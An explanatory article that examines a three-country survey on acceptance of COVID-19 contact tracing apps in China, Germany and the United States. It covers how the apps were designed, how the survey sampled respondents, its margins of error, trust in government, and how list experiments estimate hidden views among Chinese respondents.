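# Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla's survey on COVID-19 contact tracing apps in China, Germany and the United States

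## The apps and the design of the survey

A contact tracing app is a phone app that finds or warns people who have been near someone with an infectious disease. Before COVID-19, health officials did this by interviewing each patient and contacting everyone the patient could name. GAO's *Exposure Notification* (2021), a technology assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that this method struggles in a fast epidemic because it needs a very large staff and misses strangers. Governments hoped that phones would make up for these weaknesses, and by January 2021 about 48 countries had an app.

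In June 2020 Genia Kostka and Sabrina Habich-Sobiegalla, who both study contemporary China at Freie Universität Berlin, asked 6,464 people in China, Germany and the United States what they thought of contact tracing apps. The main paper on the survey is Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla's *In times of crisis* (2024), first published online in 2022 by the journal *New Media & Society*. The figures given here come from Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla's *Covid-19 contact tracing apps*, a summary written for the Berlin China-research institute MERICS, and from Kostka's *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (2023), a reanalysis in the journal *Data & Policy*. The result that drew attention was that about 80 percent of Chinese respondents accepted the apps, roughly twice the share in Germany or the United States.

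Kostka had run two similar surveys before. In 2018 she asked 2,209 Chinese internet users about social credit systems, which Chinese local governments and companies use to rate the trustworthiness of people and firms. About 80 percent approved, she reported in MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular*. In August and September 2019, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel asked 6,633 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about facial recognition. Among those who had heard of the technology, 67 percent in China and 38 percent in Germany accepted it, they reported in *Between security and convenience* (2021), so Chinese and German answers already differed widely before the pandemic. All three surveys used the same firm and recruited people in the same way, so Kostka was able to combine them in 2023, though she warns against directly comparing attitudes to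 the three technologies.

### Three kinds of app

China's Health Code came first, starting in early February 2020 in Hangzhou, the home city of the technology company Alibaba. All 31 provincial governments had adopted a version within 39 days, according to Zhang's *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps* (2022). Users opened Health Code inside Alipay or WeChat, the payment and messaging apps that most of them already had, and entered a name, a phone number and a national ID number. According to Liang's *COVID-19 and Health Code* (2020), users also registered with a face scan and reported symptoms such as fever or a dry cough every day. The system added location data from the phone's GPS and mobile network operators, and it used people's social networks and online transactions to judge whether they had met a likely carrier of the virus.

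All this data went to central servers. In Hangzhou, which Zhang examines in detail, the code drew on a data platform under the provincial Big Data Bureau, which had access to a national database of close contacts and to location records from China's three big telecoms operators. The Hangzhou system could also access databases less obviously related to the virus, including credit information.

Health Code gave each user a QR code in one of three colours. Green meant free movement. Yellow meant quarantine, for seven days in Hangzhou but fourteen in Shandong province, and red meant fourteen days of isolation or treatment for a confirmed or suspected case. The system updated the colour every midnight, so someone who visited a risky area could lose their green code by the next morning. Health Code was closer to a permit than to a warning, because its output was meant for guards at entrances as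 much as for the user.

Health Code was "not technically compulsory", as Zhang puts it, but a person without a green code could not take public transport or enter a grocery store, a restaurant or a school. Liang adds workplaces and, in some cities, checkpoints in people's own neighbourhoods. In July 2020 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, polled 5,928 people, and 90 percent of them had applied for a code.

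Germany's Corona-Warn-App did not collect users' names, email addresses, phone numbers or locations, according to BPA's *The Corona-Warn App*, an information sheet from the federal government's press office. Eigen's *Country Spotlight* (2020) describes how the app recorded contacts. Each phone sent out random codes by Bluetooth and changed them every 10 to 20 minutes. When two phones stayed within two metres of each other for 15 minutes, each logged the other's code. The log stayed on the phone, and the app deleted each entry after two weeks.

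A user who tested positive could then choose to report the result, confirming it with a number from a hotline. The user's own random codes went to a central server only at that point. Every other phone regularly checked the server's list against its own log and warned its owner if it found a match. The warning included advice on what to do, and Mayer Brown's *COVID-19 Tracing App Released in Germany* (2020) notes that it also entitled people without symptoms to a test at public expense. The government could not see who had received a warning. It had at first planned to store contacts centrally but dropped that plan in April 2020 after a dispute among scientists, accepting a later launch and a higher cost.

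Officially, Germans who refused to install the app missed only its warnings. OSW (2020), a Warsaw think tank, reported fears that employers would force staff to install it on company phones. Some people could not install the app because it needed at least an iPhone 6S or a phone running Android 6.

The United States had no national app. In May 2020 Apple and Google released a Bluetooth system that public health authorities could use to build their own apps, and state governments did so one by one. The German app used the same system, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Programmed in less than 50 Days*, so American apps worked in much the same way. According to GAO, each phone made a new key every day and derived random identifiers from it. After a positive test, the health authority issued a verification code. If the user chose to enter it, the app uploaded the recent keys, typically for the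 past 14 days, and other phones downloaded them and checked for matches. Neither names nor locations left the phone. As in Germany, people who refused to use an app missed only its warnings.

Hardly any US states had contact tracing apps when the survey took place in June 2020. A few had early apps of other kinds. Utah's, from April, let residents check their symptoms and share some of their location history with health officials, and North Dakota had an app called Care19 by the time it reopened on 1 May. Virginia launched the first exposure notification app in August. Kostka writes that more than 30 states had adopted contact tracing apps by the end of 2020, but the Government Accountability Office's own inventory found exposure notification apps in only 26 of 56 states and territories in June 2021.

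### What people had in front of them

In June 2020, Chinese respondents had lived with their system for about four months and needed it to enter a shop, while most Americans were judging an app they did not yet have. Germany's app came out on 16 June and had 12.2 million downloads within a week, according to Mayer Brown. That was a quick start, but most of the country's roughly 83 million people still did not have it. Kostka gives only the month of the survey, so some Germans may have answered before they could download the app.

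The survey counts people as accepting contact tracing apps if they said they strongly or somewhat accept them, whether or not they had installed one. In China nearly everyone had a code, whatever they thought of it, while an American could strongly support the apps and have none to install.

Differences between the apps also limit what a gap between countries can show. China's app differed from those in the other two countries in how much data it took, who held the data, whether people could refuse to use it, and how long they had used it. Higher acceptance in China could equally reflect a more relaxed attitude to state data collection in general or experience with this particular system, and a single question about acceptance cannot separate the two. That experience could also affect acceptance in either direction, since people may resent a code that can confine them at home for a week or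 be grateful that it lets them back into restaurants. Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla lean towards gratitude, suggesting that Chinese users may have linked the code to the hope of a normal daily life.

Germany and the United States are easier to compare. Their apps were voluntary and had nearly identical designs, so the main difference was that Germany's had just been released and most of the American ones had not.

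### How the survey found its respondents

The survey firm used river sampling, which means recruiting people as they use apps and websites instead of drawing them at random from a list of the population. It recruited them through offer walls, screens inside an app where users earn small rewards for completing tasks. Respondents filled in a questionnaire in return for something like a voucher, an extra feature in the app or a small PayPal payment. The firm worked with a network of more than 40,000 apps and mobile sites, and respondents came through more than 100 of them. Kostka gives Amazon, Instagram, the decorating game Design Home and the messaging service Line as examples. China blocks Instagram and Line, so the Chinese respondents presumably came through other apps or sites.

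People did not learn the topic until they had opted in. This was sensible, because those with strong feelings for or against tracing apps would otherwise have been the most likely to take part. After a short screening, the firm sent each person to a survey that matched them. Kostka and colleagues report that, for the 2019 survey, the firm also discarded questionnaires that people had finished suspiciously fast or filled with strings of identical answers. They report that around 70 percent of users in each country completed that survey.

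The firm recruited people aged 18 to 65 to fill quotas for age and gender. In China it also used quotas for region, with 42 percent of respondents from the east, 37 percent from the centre and 21 percent from the west. The final samples were 2,201 people in China, 2,083 in Germany and 2,180 in the United States. Weighting then corrected for underfilled groups by counting their members slightly more, with a maximum weight of 1.4. The 2018 survey had needed weights of up to 2.0, which suggests that the quotas filled more evenly this time.

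### What the margin of error covers

Kostka states an overall margin of error of 2.1 percentage points. The standard formula for a simple random sample, at 95 percent confidence, reproduces it from the Chinese sample:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,201) ≈ 0.0209, or 2.1 points

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for a question that splits people evenly, when sampling error is largest. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the estimate needed for 95 percent confidence. The German and American samples also give 2.1 after rounding, so the figure is a margin for each country, despite the word "overall". For all 6,464 respondents together, the formula would give 1.2.

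The margin of error on a difference between two countries is about 3 percentage points, because both samples contribute error. Weighting widens the margins slightly. If the weights in a country average 1 and none exceeds 1.4, that country's own margin could rise to at most about 2.5 points. These margins are too small to explain the gap between China and the other two countries, but they matter for small differences between Germans and Americans.

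The bigger problem is that the margin-of-error formula assumes random sampling, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. In river sampling nobody knows those chances, because an offer wall can reach millions of users and there is no fixed list of people invited. The 2.1 points are therefore the margin one would expect for a random sample of the same size. They do not measure how far people who answer questionnaires for vouchers differ from people who don't, and recruiting ten times as many respondents would shrink the margin without changing that difference. Quotas help only with the traits they cover. They can give the sample the right number of women aged 30, but those women still all come from the people browsing an offer wall.

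The survey most obviously left out people who are not online. It also excluded everyone over 65 by design, although the virus was most dangerous to old people. The age limit hides some of the digital divide as well. GAO cites another survey, from early 2021, in which 85 percent of American adults owned a smartphone, but only 61 percent of those aged 65 and over did. The survey also missed internet users who would never click on an offer to take part, perhaps because they dislike handing over data.

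Kostka expects all this to make the results too favourable to the technology. People who take online surveys may already have an affinity for technology, and a reward for taking part may put them in a better mood about it, so the true share of doubters could be larger than the survey found. That seems right as to direction, but she gives no estimate of the size. (Chinese respondents may also have kept doubts to themselves for political reasons, which is a separate problem.)

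There is little reason to assume that this bias was equally strong in all three countries. Internet use was less widespread in China than in Germany or the United States in 2020, so the Chinese sample leaves out a larger part of the population. It also leaves out people who had no smartphone to show at entrances and probably had the most trouble with Health Code. An equally strong bias would inflate acceptance in each country but leave the gaps between them roughly intact.

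## How many people accepted the apps, and who they were

Acceptance in Germany and the United States was about half the Chinese level, but most people there were not against the apps. A third or more gave a neutral answer.

| Answer | China | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly or somewhat accept | 80% | 41% | 39% |
| Neither accept nor oppose | 17% | 33% | 38% |
| Strongly or somewhat oppose | 2% | 27% | 22% |

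The first row comes from the MERICS summary by Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla, and the other two come from the 2023 reanalysis by Kostka. The columns add up to 99 or 101 because the figures were rounded separately in each source.

Kostka also gives the number of people who opposed the apps or were neutral. Subtracting them from each sample leaves the people who accepted, and from there one can work out how opinion split among those who took a side:

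China: 1,776 / (1,776 + 55) ≈ 97%

Germany: 843 / (843 + 557) ≈ 60%

United States: 855 / (855 + 486) ≈ 64%

So most Germans and Americans with an opinion were in favour of the apps. China is still more than 30 points ahead, but it is no longer fair to call the apps twice as popular there. Support was 2 points higher in Germany than in the United States in the table, but is 4 points lower among people with an opinion. Sampling error alone could produce either difference. It is safer to say that Germans were more often opposed and Americans more often neutral.

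Kostka calls respondents who oppose the apps "strong doubters" and groups them with neutral respondents as "digital doubters." She includes the neutral respondents because she thinks Chinese respondents with doubts probably chose the neutral answer as the safer one. By this definition, 19 percent of Chinese, 60 percent of German and 61 percent of American respondents were digital doubters. Her abstract uses the same term for much smaller groups, up to 10 percent in China and 30 percent in Germany, but those figures leave out neutral answers and cover other technologies too. Counting neutral answers as doubt is plausible for China but less so for the United States, where a neutral answer may only mean that someone had never seen such an app. Even if every neutral Chinese respondent secretly opposed the apps, 80 percent still said they accepted them.

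### How to read the odds ratios

To find out who the doubters were, Kostka used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes with two values. It estimates how several traits and beliefs relate to the outcome at the same time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance that a respondent opposes the apps, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Each x stands for a trait or belief. For example, x might be 1 for someone who expects privacy violations and 0 for someone who does not. The odds ratio, e to the power of b, is the first person's odds divided by the second's if they are alike in everything else in the model. The trait or belief goes with more opposition if the ratio is above 1 and less if it is below 1.

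An invented example shows the size of such an effect. Suppose 22 percent of people who do not expect privacy violations oppose the apps. Their odds of opposing are 0.22 / 0.78, or about 0.28. If expecting violations has an odds ratio of 2, the odds rise to 0.56, and the chance of opposing rises to 0.56 / 1.56, or about 36 percent, which is less than double. Starting from 2 percent, roughly the Chinese level of opposition, the same ratio gives about 4 percent, almost exactly double. According to *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio*, an odds ratio is a good approximation of the ratio of the chances when the chances are below about 10 percent.

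An odds ratio of 2 would therefore mean 14 more opponents per hundred people in the first case and only 2 more in the second. The Chinese estimates are also uncertain because only 55 people in the sample opposed the apps. If a factor shows no link with opposition in China, there may have been too few opponents to detect one.

Kostka ran two models for each country. One predicts who opposes the apps, and the other predicts who does not accept them, whether opposed or neutral. The directions of the associations reported below come from these models and the MERICS summary.

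### Expected harms and benefits

Respondents saw a list of possible consequences and ticked those they thought the apps would have. Germans and Americans who ticked privacy violations or government surveillance were more likely to be digital doubters. In China, people who expected privacy violations were more likely to be strong doubters, but Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla report no such link for surveillance. Two other consequences on the list, discrimination against people who test positive and commercial use of the data, are not among the factors they name as mattering.

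Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla take this as evidence against the common belief that Chinese people do not care about privacy. In their reading, Chinese respondents distrusted technology companies but were more relaxed about the government, while Germans and Americans tended to be warier of the government than of companies. They suggest that Chinese media seldom discuss how the state uses personal data, and that people are used to the *dang'an*, China's long-standing system of personal files.

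The survey listed four possible benefits of the apps, which were fewer infections, isolation of infected people, safer outings and better health information. In all three countries, people who expected better health information were less likely to be strong doubters, and people who did not think the apps made it safer to go out were more likely to be digital doubters. Doubt that the apps helped isolate infected people mattered only in Germany and the United States. Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla also report that people who expected fewer infections were more likely to accept the apps. They found that Chinese respondents rated the apps' effectiveness highest.

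Kostka interprets these results through the privacy calculus, the theory that people decide whether to disclose data by weighing expected benefits against expected risks. She concludes that people are sceptical of the apps more often because they see little benefit than because they fear the risks. *Facilitators and barriers to the adoption of mHealth apps*, a review of research on contact tracing apps, instead identifies privacy and security concerns as the main barriers. The two findings are compatible, because people who expect no benefit from an app will reject it over even a small privacy risk.

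### Other beliefs, experience and background

Respondents also chose who they thought was most capable of managing the pandemic. Across the three countries, 44 percent chose the central government and 38 percent chose individuals. Chinese respondents favoured the government, while Americans favoured individuals. Acceptance of the apps was particularly low among Germans and Americans who chose individuals, perhaps because a tracing app is a collective tool that depends on a health authority. Answers to this question overlap with trust in government, which is itself strongly linked to acceptance.

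In China, 3 percent of respondents believed the pandemic was a conspiracy, compared with 13 percent in Germany and 21 percent in the United States. Believers were less likely to accept the apps in all three countries, most clearly in the United States. But conspiracy belief cannot explain much of the gap in acceptance with China. Even if no American believer accepted the apps, the 39 percent of the sample who did would all come from the other 79 percent, which is an acceptance rate of about 49 percent among non-believers. The same calculation gives 47 percent for Germany, and both rates are far below China's 80 percent.

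People who had used similar apps were also more favourable. They made up 41 percent of respondents in China (about 900 people), 29 percent in Germany (about 600) and 35 percent in the United States (about 770). The Chinese figure is surprisingly low for a country where nearly everyone had a Health Code, so many respondents must have been thinking of other health apps. The differences in experience between countries are also too small to explain much of the differences in acceptance, since China leads Germany by 12 percentage points in experience and by 39 in acceptance.

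Age, gender, education and income mostly made no clear difference. In Germany, older people, women and people with higher incomes were less likely to be doubters. The same was true of better-educated people and people with higher incomes in China, and of better-educated people in the United States. Whether someone lived in a city or the countryside did not matter.

### Why these links do not show causes

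Each person filled in the questionnaire only once, so the survey cannot show which attitude came first. The problem is worst for perceived effectiveness. People may accept an app because they think it is likely to prevent infections, but people who already like the app, or the government behind it, may tick every benefit on the list, and those who dislike it may tick every harm. Either explanation would produce the same odds ratios. Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla themselves suggest that the apps seemed more effective in China partly because more people used them there, which would make perceived effectiveness a result of wide use. A third factor, such as fear of the virus, could also raise both acceptance and perceived effectiveness.

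Experience with health apps has the same weakness, because people who like these apps are more likely to try them. Statistical controls can adjust only for factors the survey measured.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Simon Munzert of the Hertie School in Berlin and four colleagues. They randomly assigned Germans to different ways of promoting the Corona-Warn-App, then used mobile tracking data to see who installed it. In *Tracking and promoting the usage of a COVID-19 contact tracing app* (2021), they report that informative and motivational videos had very little effect, while small payments strongly increased uptake. The experiment measured uptake rather than acceptance, and the videos may have failed to change anyone's beliefs. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that explaining the benefits would have changed Germans' minds.

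### A second survey with the same ranking

A team at Ruhr University Bochum surveyed the same three countries at almost the same time for *Apps Against the Spread* (Utz, Becker and colleagues, 2020). They questioned about 1,000 people in each country, starting with Germany in early June, then the United States in July and China in late July and early August. Each person read short descriptions of ten imaginary apps and rated how likely they were to use each one on a seven-point scale. Two of the ten were contact tracing apps. The others checked symptoms, enforced quarantine, gave information or served as a health certificate. The descriptions varied at random in eight features, including what data the app collected and who received it, which made 50,625 descriptions possible.

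In China, 80 percent of answers about contact tracing apps were above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 37 percent in Germany and 32 percent in the United States. The Chinese figure matches Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla's, but this is partly a coincidence, since the questions differed.

In the Berlin survey, the gap could have come from differences between the real apps. It was just as wide in the Bochum survey, where those differences cannot explain it because people in all three countries judged descriptions drawn from the same pool. Chinese respondents' experience with Health Code remains a possible explanation.

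Random assignment also lets Utz and colleagues estimate how a feature affects people's answers. Collecting data that could uniquely identify the user lowered the odds of a more willing answer by about 26 percent in Germany and 15 percent in the United States, but raised them by about 11 percent in China. Sending data to the police made Germans and Americans less willing and had no clear effect on Chinese respondents. The odds of a willing answer about contact tracing apps were nearly seven times as high in China as in Germany, so these effects are modest and no single feature comes close to explaining the gap.

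People in all three countries were less willing to accept an app if it sent data to private companies. This fits Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla's point that Chinese people distrust companies, but it is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that Germans and Americans were more relaxed about companies.

When the team asked people to describe the apps' drawbacks in their own words, 24 percent of the Chinese who answered mentioned privacy, compared with 40 percent of the Germans and 44 percent of the Americans. Surveillance came up in 174 German answers, 70 American answers and one Chinese answer. The Chinese pattern matches the one Kostka found, with some concern about privacy and almost none, at least openly, about the state.

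In Utz and colleagues' survey, about 21 percent of Americans answered "very unlikely" for all ten apps, as did 15 percent of Germans and fewer than 1 percent of Chinese. In Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla's survey, Germans opposed contact tracing apps more often than Americans did. These findings could both be true if German opposition depended more on the details of the app, while more Americans rejected the whole idea. The results differ more clearly on gender in Germany, where Utz and colleagues found men more willing and Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla found women less doubtful, though gender probably mattered little.

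### Why another survey found 75 percent support

*Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (Altmann, Milsom and colleagues, 2020) seems at first to contradict both surveys. Of the 5,995 people it surveyed in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, 74.8 percent said they would "definitely" or "probably" install a contact tracing app. Support was lowest in Germany and the United States, but in every country at least 68 percent said they would install the app or keep it if it came preinstalled.

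The text before the question is a more likely cause of the higher figure than the question's wording. The question asked about installing an app, which takes more commitment than accepting one, so the wording should have produced a lower figure. The text explained how the app would work and that it would not access contacts or photos. The British version also told people that the app would help protect their family and friends, and that with enough users it "might even stop" the epidemic entirely. Respondents in the Berlin survey did not need to know anything about the apps.

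People also had to pass a comprehension check to reach the main questionnaire, and only about 60 percent of those who agreed to take part did. In a repeat of the German survey, people who failed the check were less willing to install the app, so excluding them raised the measured support. But the check cannot fully explain the high support, because if only 40 percent of the people it removed had said yes, overall support would still have been about 61 percent. Online recruitment does not seem to explain it either, because the German repeat used a panel recruited at random offline and got almost the same results.

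The remaining possible explanation is timing. Altmann and colleagues ran their survey between 20 March and 10 April 2020, when Europe was in its first lockdowns and none of the five countries had an app. Another German study, *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021), helps to separate the effect of timing from that of wording, because it asked Germans about three hypothetical tracking apps in the same spring.

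| Survey of Germans | Dates in 2020 | What people judged | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altmann and colleagues | 20 March to 10 April | One imaginary app, explained at length | At least 68% |
| Kozyreva and colleagues | 30 March to 22 April | One of three imaginary apps | 55–64% |
| Utz and colleagues | 9 to 11 June | Imaginary contact tracing apps with random features | 37% |
| Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla | June | Contact tracing apps in general | 41% |

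The two spring surveys differ by perhaps 5 to 15 points, a rough estimate of how much the long explanation and the comprehension check added. The drop between April and June is larger. By June, infections in Germany had fallen and the public had spent weeks arguing about a real app. Fear of a local outbreak probably explains little of the drop, since Altmann and colleagues found almost no link between a region's death rate and support for the app. The shock of the first weeks may have affected whole countries at once.

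The high spring figures may also help explain the neutral answers in the Berlin survey. Altmann and colleagues found that very few people said they would not install the app, even in Germany and the United States. If a page of favorable explanation was enough to produce that result, many of the Germans and Americans who answered "neither" in June may have done so more because they lacked information than because they lacked enthusiasm.

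Stated support is still a poor guide to what people do later. In late August and early September, 36 percent of the Germans whom Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed said they had downloaded the Corona-Warn-App, and by November the figure was 41 percent. In the second round of the Bochum team's follow-up, *52 Weeks Later* (2023), 31 percent of Germans were willing to use a contact tracing app and 32 percent said they were using the Corona-Warn-App. Both results are much closer to those of the June surveys than to the levels hoped for in the spring.

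## Trust in government and how to read the Chinese answers

Trust in government differed between the three countries more than any other attitude that Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla report. In China, 78 percent of respondents said they trusted their country's government institutions "a lot", compared with 20 percent in Germany and 8 percent in the United States. Within each country, people who trusted the government more were more likely to accept the apps. In her reanalysis, Kostka also found that people who trusted their government little or not at all were more likely to be digital doubters in all three countries.

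A similar link appeared before the pandemic, in Kostka's 2018 survey on social credit systems. Chinese respondents with less confidence in the government were more likely to have doubts about these systems, and those with no confidence were the most likely.

The American figure counts only people who said they trusted their government "a lot." Many people with moderate trust will have chosen a weaker answer, so the other 92 percent did not all distrust the government.

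### Can trust explain the gap between countries?

A link between trust and acceptance within each country could explain the gap between countries, but only if the link is strong enough. Suppose that trust alone decided who accepted the apps. People who trusted their government a lot would accept them at some rate h, everyone else would accept them at a lower rate r, and both rates would be the same everywhere. Before rounding to whole percentages, acceptance was 80.7 percent in China and 40.5 percent in Germany, so:

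China: 0.78h + 0.22r = 0.807

Germany: 0.20h + 0.80r = 0.405

Subtracting the German line from the Chinese one gives h − r = 0.402 / 0.58 ≈ 0.693. That makes h about 96 percent and r about 27 percent. The same rates then predict acceptance in the United States:

0.08 × 0.959 + 0.92 × 0.266 ≈ 0.32, or 32%

The survey found 39 percent, so the prediction is too low by more than sampling error would explain, though not wildly off. The test is also weak, because two unknown rates can nearly always be made to fit two countries, leaving the United States as the only check. Three countries can illustrate the idea but are too few to establish it.

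The example also depends on a very strong link between trust and acceptance within each country, with nearly all trusting Germans accepting the apps and only about a quarter of the others doing so. If instead 60 percent of trusting Germans accepted them, the figure for the rest would be 36 percent. With China's level of trust, Germany would then reach about 55 percent acceptance, and trust would account for only 14 of the 40 points between the two countries. Kostka has made her data public, so anyone could replace the assumed 60 percent with the real figure.

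Another reason for caution is that strong trust in government was two and a half times as common in Germany as in the United States, yet acceptance of the apps was barely higher.

Trust could also be partly a result of the pandemic, because people may trust a government more when its measures seem to work. In China, trust in the national government could rise only slightly because it was already high. It went from 95 percent in 2018 to 98 percent in 2020, according to survey data cited in *Living in the era of codes* (Yu, 2022).

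### Trust in the state and trust in companies

People may trust their government in general but not want it to hold their data. Other research supports Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla's view that Chinese people are warier of technology companies than of the state, the reverse of what seemed true in Germany and the United States. Steinhardt, Holzschuh and MacDonald's *Dreading Big Brother or Dreading Big Profit?* (2022) found widespread concern in China about how companies handle personal information. Kostka cites the same study as finding that few Chinese people worried about government data collection, though those who did not share the state's ideology worried somewhat more. Yu summarizes several other surveys in which most Chinese people supported the Health Code and trusted the government over private companies to protect personal data.

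Companies helped build the apps in all three countries, but Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla think respondents saw them mainly as government projects. If so, that perception would have helped the app in China and hurt the apps in Germany and the United States.

Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla suggest three reasons why Chinese respondents were more relaxed about the state. Media debate was limited, people were familiar with the state's personal files, and refusing a technology that the government endorses can be difficult. The survey could test only the first reason, and only indirectly. If people accepted the app because they did not know about surveillance, those who did expect surveillance should have been more doubtful. The survey found no such link in China, but with only 55 opponents in the sample this is weak evidence. It could not measure the effect of the other two reasons because they hardly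 vary among respondents. Everyone in China is familiar with the state's personal files, and almost everyone needed a green code to enter a shop, an arrangement Yu calls "soft coercion".

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, directly tested how information about surveillance affects support for it. In March and April 2023 they ran the same experiment on two samples of Chinese internet users (1,049 and 1,084 people). Everyone read that digital surveillance helps to fight crime and control epidemics. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor citizens, some that the state uses it against dissent, and some both. One example, taken from Chinese state media, was that officials had used health codes to stop people from withdrawing money from their bank accounts. Respondents then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

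Support for tracking phone locations averaged about 2.7. People who had read about both monitoring and repression were less supportive than those who had read only about the benefits, by 0.24 points in one sample and 0.30 in the other. Limited public debate therefore probably raises acceptance in China. Reading a short text had a modest effect, at most about a tenth of the scale's range, though years of open debate might have a larger one. Chen and Zhan also found that people with more political trust were more supportive of all four kinds of surveillance, which matches the link in the Berlin survey.

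### The problem of preference falsification

All of this assumes that Chinese respondents said what they thought. Kostka accepts that her results may have been affected by preference falsification, which means giving an answer other than one's real view because the real view seems risky to state. She writes that dissent from officially endorsed technology is difficult in China, and that cautious respondents may have feared reprisals and underreported their worries about surveillance in particular.

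Other Chinese polls on the Health Code cannot settle whether Chinese respondents gave their real views. According to Zhang, people gave the code an average of 8.49 out of 10 in a *People's Daily* poll in July 2020. But the *People's Daily* is the Communist Party's own newspaper, and people who hide their views from foreign academics have even more reason to hide them from the Party. The survey by Utz and colleagues found high acceptance in China, but it also asked people directly, so the agreement between these results shows only that people answer direct questions consistently.

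### How a list experiment works

A list experiment measures a sensitive opinion without asking anyone to reveal it. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, ran one on trust in government with 1,602 Chinese internet users between April and June 2018. The part on the central government worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned people to groups at random.
2. The control group saw a list of neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Each person said how many of the four they trusted, but not which ones.
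3. Another group saw the same list with the central government added, and again gave only a number.
4. The researchers subtracted the control group's average from the other group's average.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference should come from the added item. If the control group trusted 2.00 items on average and the group with the added item trusted 2.77 (invented numbers), the difference would mean that about 77 percent of people trust the central government. Nobody can tell from an answer of "three" whether the government was one of the three.

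The list doesn't protect people who trust everything on it or nothing on it, because the number they give reveals their answers. This is presumably why it includes drug users, whom few people trust. Cautious people may also guess the researchers' aim and still hide their view, and others may misunderstand the task.

List experiments are also imprecise. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) used one with more than 12,000 respondents in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, and their estimate still has a margin of error of plus or minus 5 points. The direct question they compared it with, from another large survey, has a margin of 0.7 points.

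### What list experiments have found in China

Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) used list experiments with an online sample to test four politically sensitive questions, including one about confidence in the national government. According to Nicholson and Huang, confidence was 25 points lower in the list experiment than when people were asked directly. Hickel's blog post on this research, *Support for government in China*, gives the list estimate as 66 percent, which implies that about 91 percent expressed confidence when asked directly. Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) found a gap of 28 points for trust in national leaders, also in an online sample.

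Nicholson and Huang found a smaller gap. About 90 percent of respondents said directly that they trusted the central government, while the list experiment estimated 77 percent. For local government the gap was only 5 points. It was much larger for the abolition of the presidential term limit, which had happened just before the survey. Among people who took a side, 60 percent supported the abolition when asked directly, but the list experiment estimated only about 37 percent.

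Tang (2016) found a gap of just 4 points in face-to-face interviews from 2012 and 2013. Nicholson and Huang suggest that the question may have become more sensitive since then. Hickel reports a later study with a much larger gap, which put support for Xi Jinping at 65 to 70 percent, compared with about 95 percent when people were asked directly. Its fieldwork began in June 2020, the same month as the Berlin survey.

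The newest results, from Li and colleagues, concern county and district officials. In a 2015 list experiment, 23 percent of people trusted these officials, compared with 38 percent who said they did when asked directly in a 2014 survey. This comparison is rougher than the others because the figures come from different surveys and because the direct question used a scale from 0 to 10, on which the researchers chose to count 6 or higher as trust.

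| Experiment | Subject | Direct question | List experiment | Share of stated support that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Central government | 92% | 88% | 4% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Central government | 90% | 77% | 15% |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | National government | About 91% | 66% | 27% |
| Study reported by Hickel | Xi Jinping | About 95% | 65–70% | 26–32% |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | National leaders | About 90% | 62% | 31% |
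| Nicholson and Huang | Removal of the term limit | 60% | 37% | 38% |
| Li and colleagues | County and district officials | 38% | 23% | 38% |

The last column is the gap divided by the direct answer. It estimates the share of people expressing support who did not mean it, assuming that nobody hid their support.

Shen and Truex's *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) gives some reason to doubt that pretence is widespread. It found that people in many authoritarian countries skip questions about their government no more often than people in democracies, which suggests that the questions may not feel very dangerous. But it found more self-censorship in countries where no one can compete for the top office in elections, such as China. People can also lie instead of skipping a question. In the research that Li and colleagues review, better-educated and richer Chinese people were less likely to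 refuse an answer but more likely to give a false one.

Li and colleagues found that people with health insurance reported more trust in local officials when asked directly, but this link disappeared in the list experiment. False answers can therefore create correlations as well as raise totals. In the Berlin survey, a cautious Chinese respondent might have claimed both to trust the government and to accept the app, which would link the two answers even if the real opinions were unrelated. Such caution can hardly explain why the same link appeared in Germany and the United States, where people had much less to fear.

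### How well the authors' replies hold up

Kostka points out that respondents knew the researchers would anonymise identifying data and use the answers only for research. The on-screen promise helps only if respondents believe it, and those who fear reprisals may not.

Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla also say that the Chinese trust figure "must be to some extent discounted", but not by how much. Even a small discount matters for the earlier example. If fewer than about 74 percent of Chinese respondents truly trusted their government a lot, trust alone could not produce the gap with Germany, even if every trusting person in both countries accepted the apps. Anyone who discounts the trust figure would therefore need to find another cause for part of the gap or discount the acceptance figure too.

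The third reply is Kostka's decision to count neutral answers as possible doubt. Some evidence supports this. In Nicholson and Huang's study, the list experiment suggested that only 44 percent of people who gave a neutral answer about the term limit supported its removal. Chen and Zhan left out a neutral option because people can use it to avoid a sensitive question. If 56 percent of the neutral Chinese respondents in the Berlin survey were likewise hidden opponents, opposition to the apps would rise from 2 percent to about 12 percent. But this correction does not account for people who falsely said they accepted the apps, and they matter most for the comparison with Germany.

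### How much falsification would close the gap

To bring China down to Germany's level, acceptance would have to fall by 40.2 points, from 80.7 to 40.5 percent:

40.2 / 80.7 ≈ 0.50

If the Germans answered honestly, acceptance in China would be as low as in Germany only if about half of the Chinese respondents who said they accepted the apps, roughly 885 of 1,776, were insincere.

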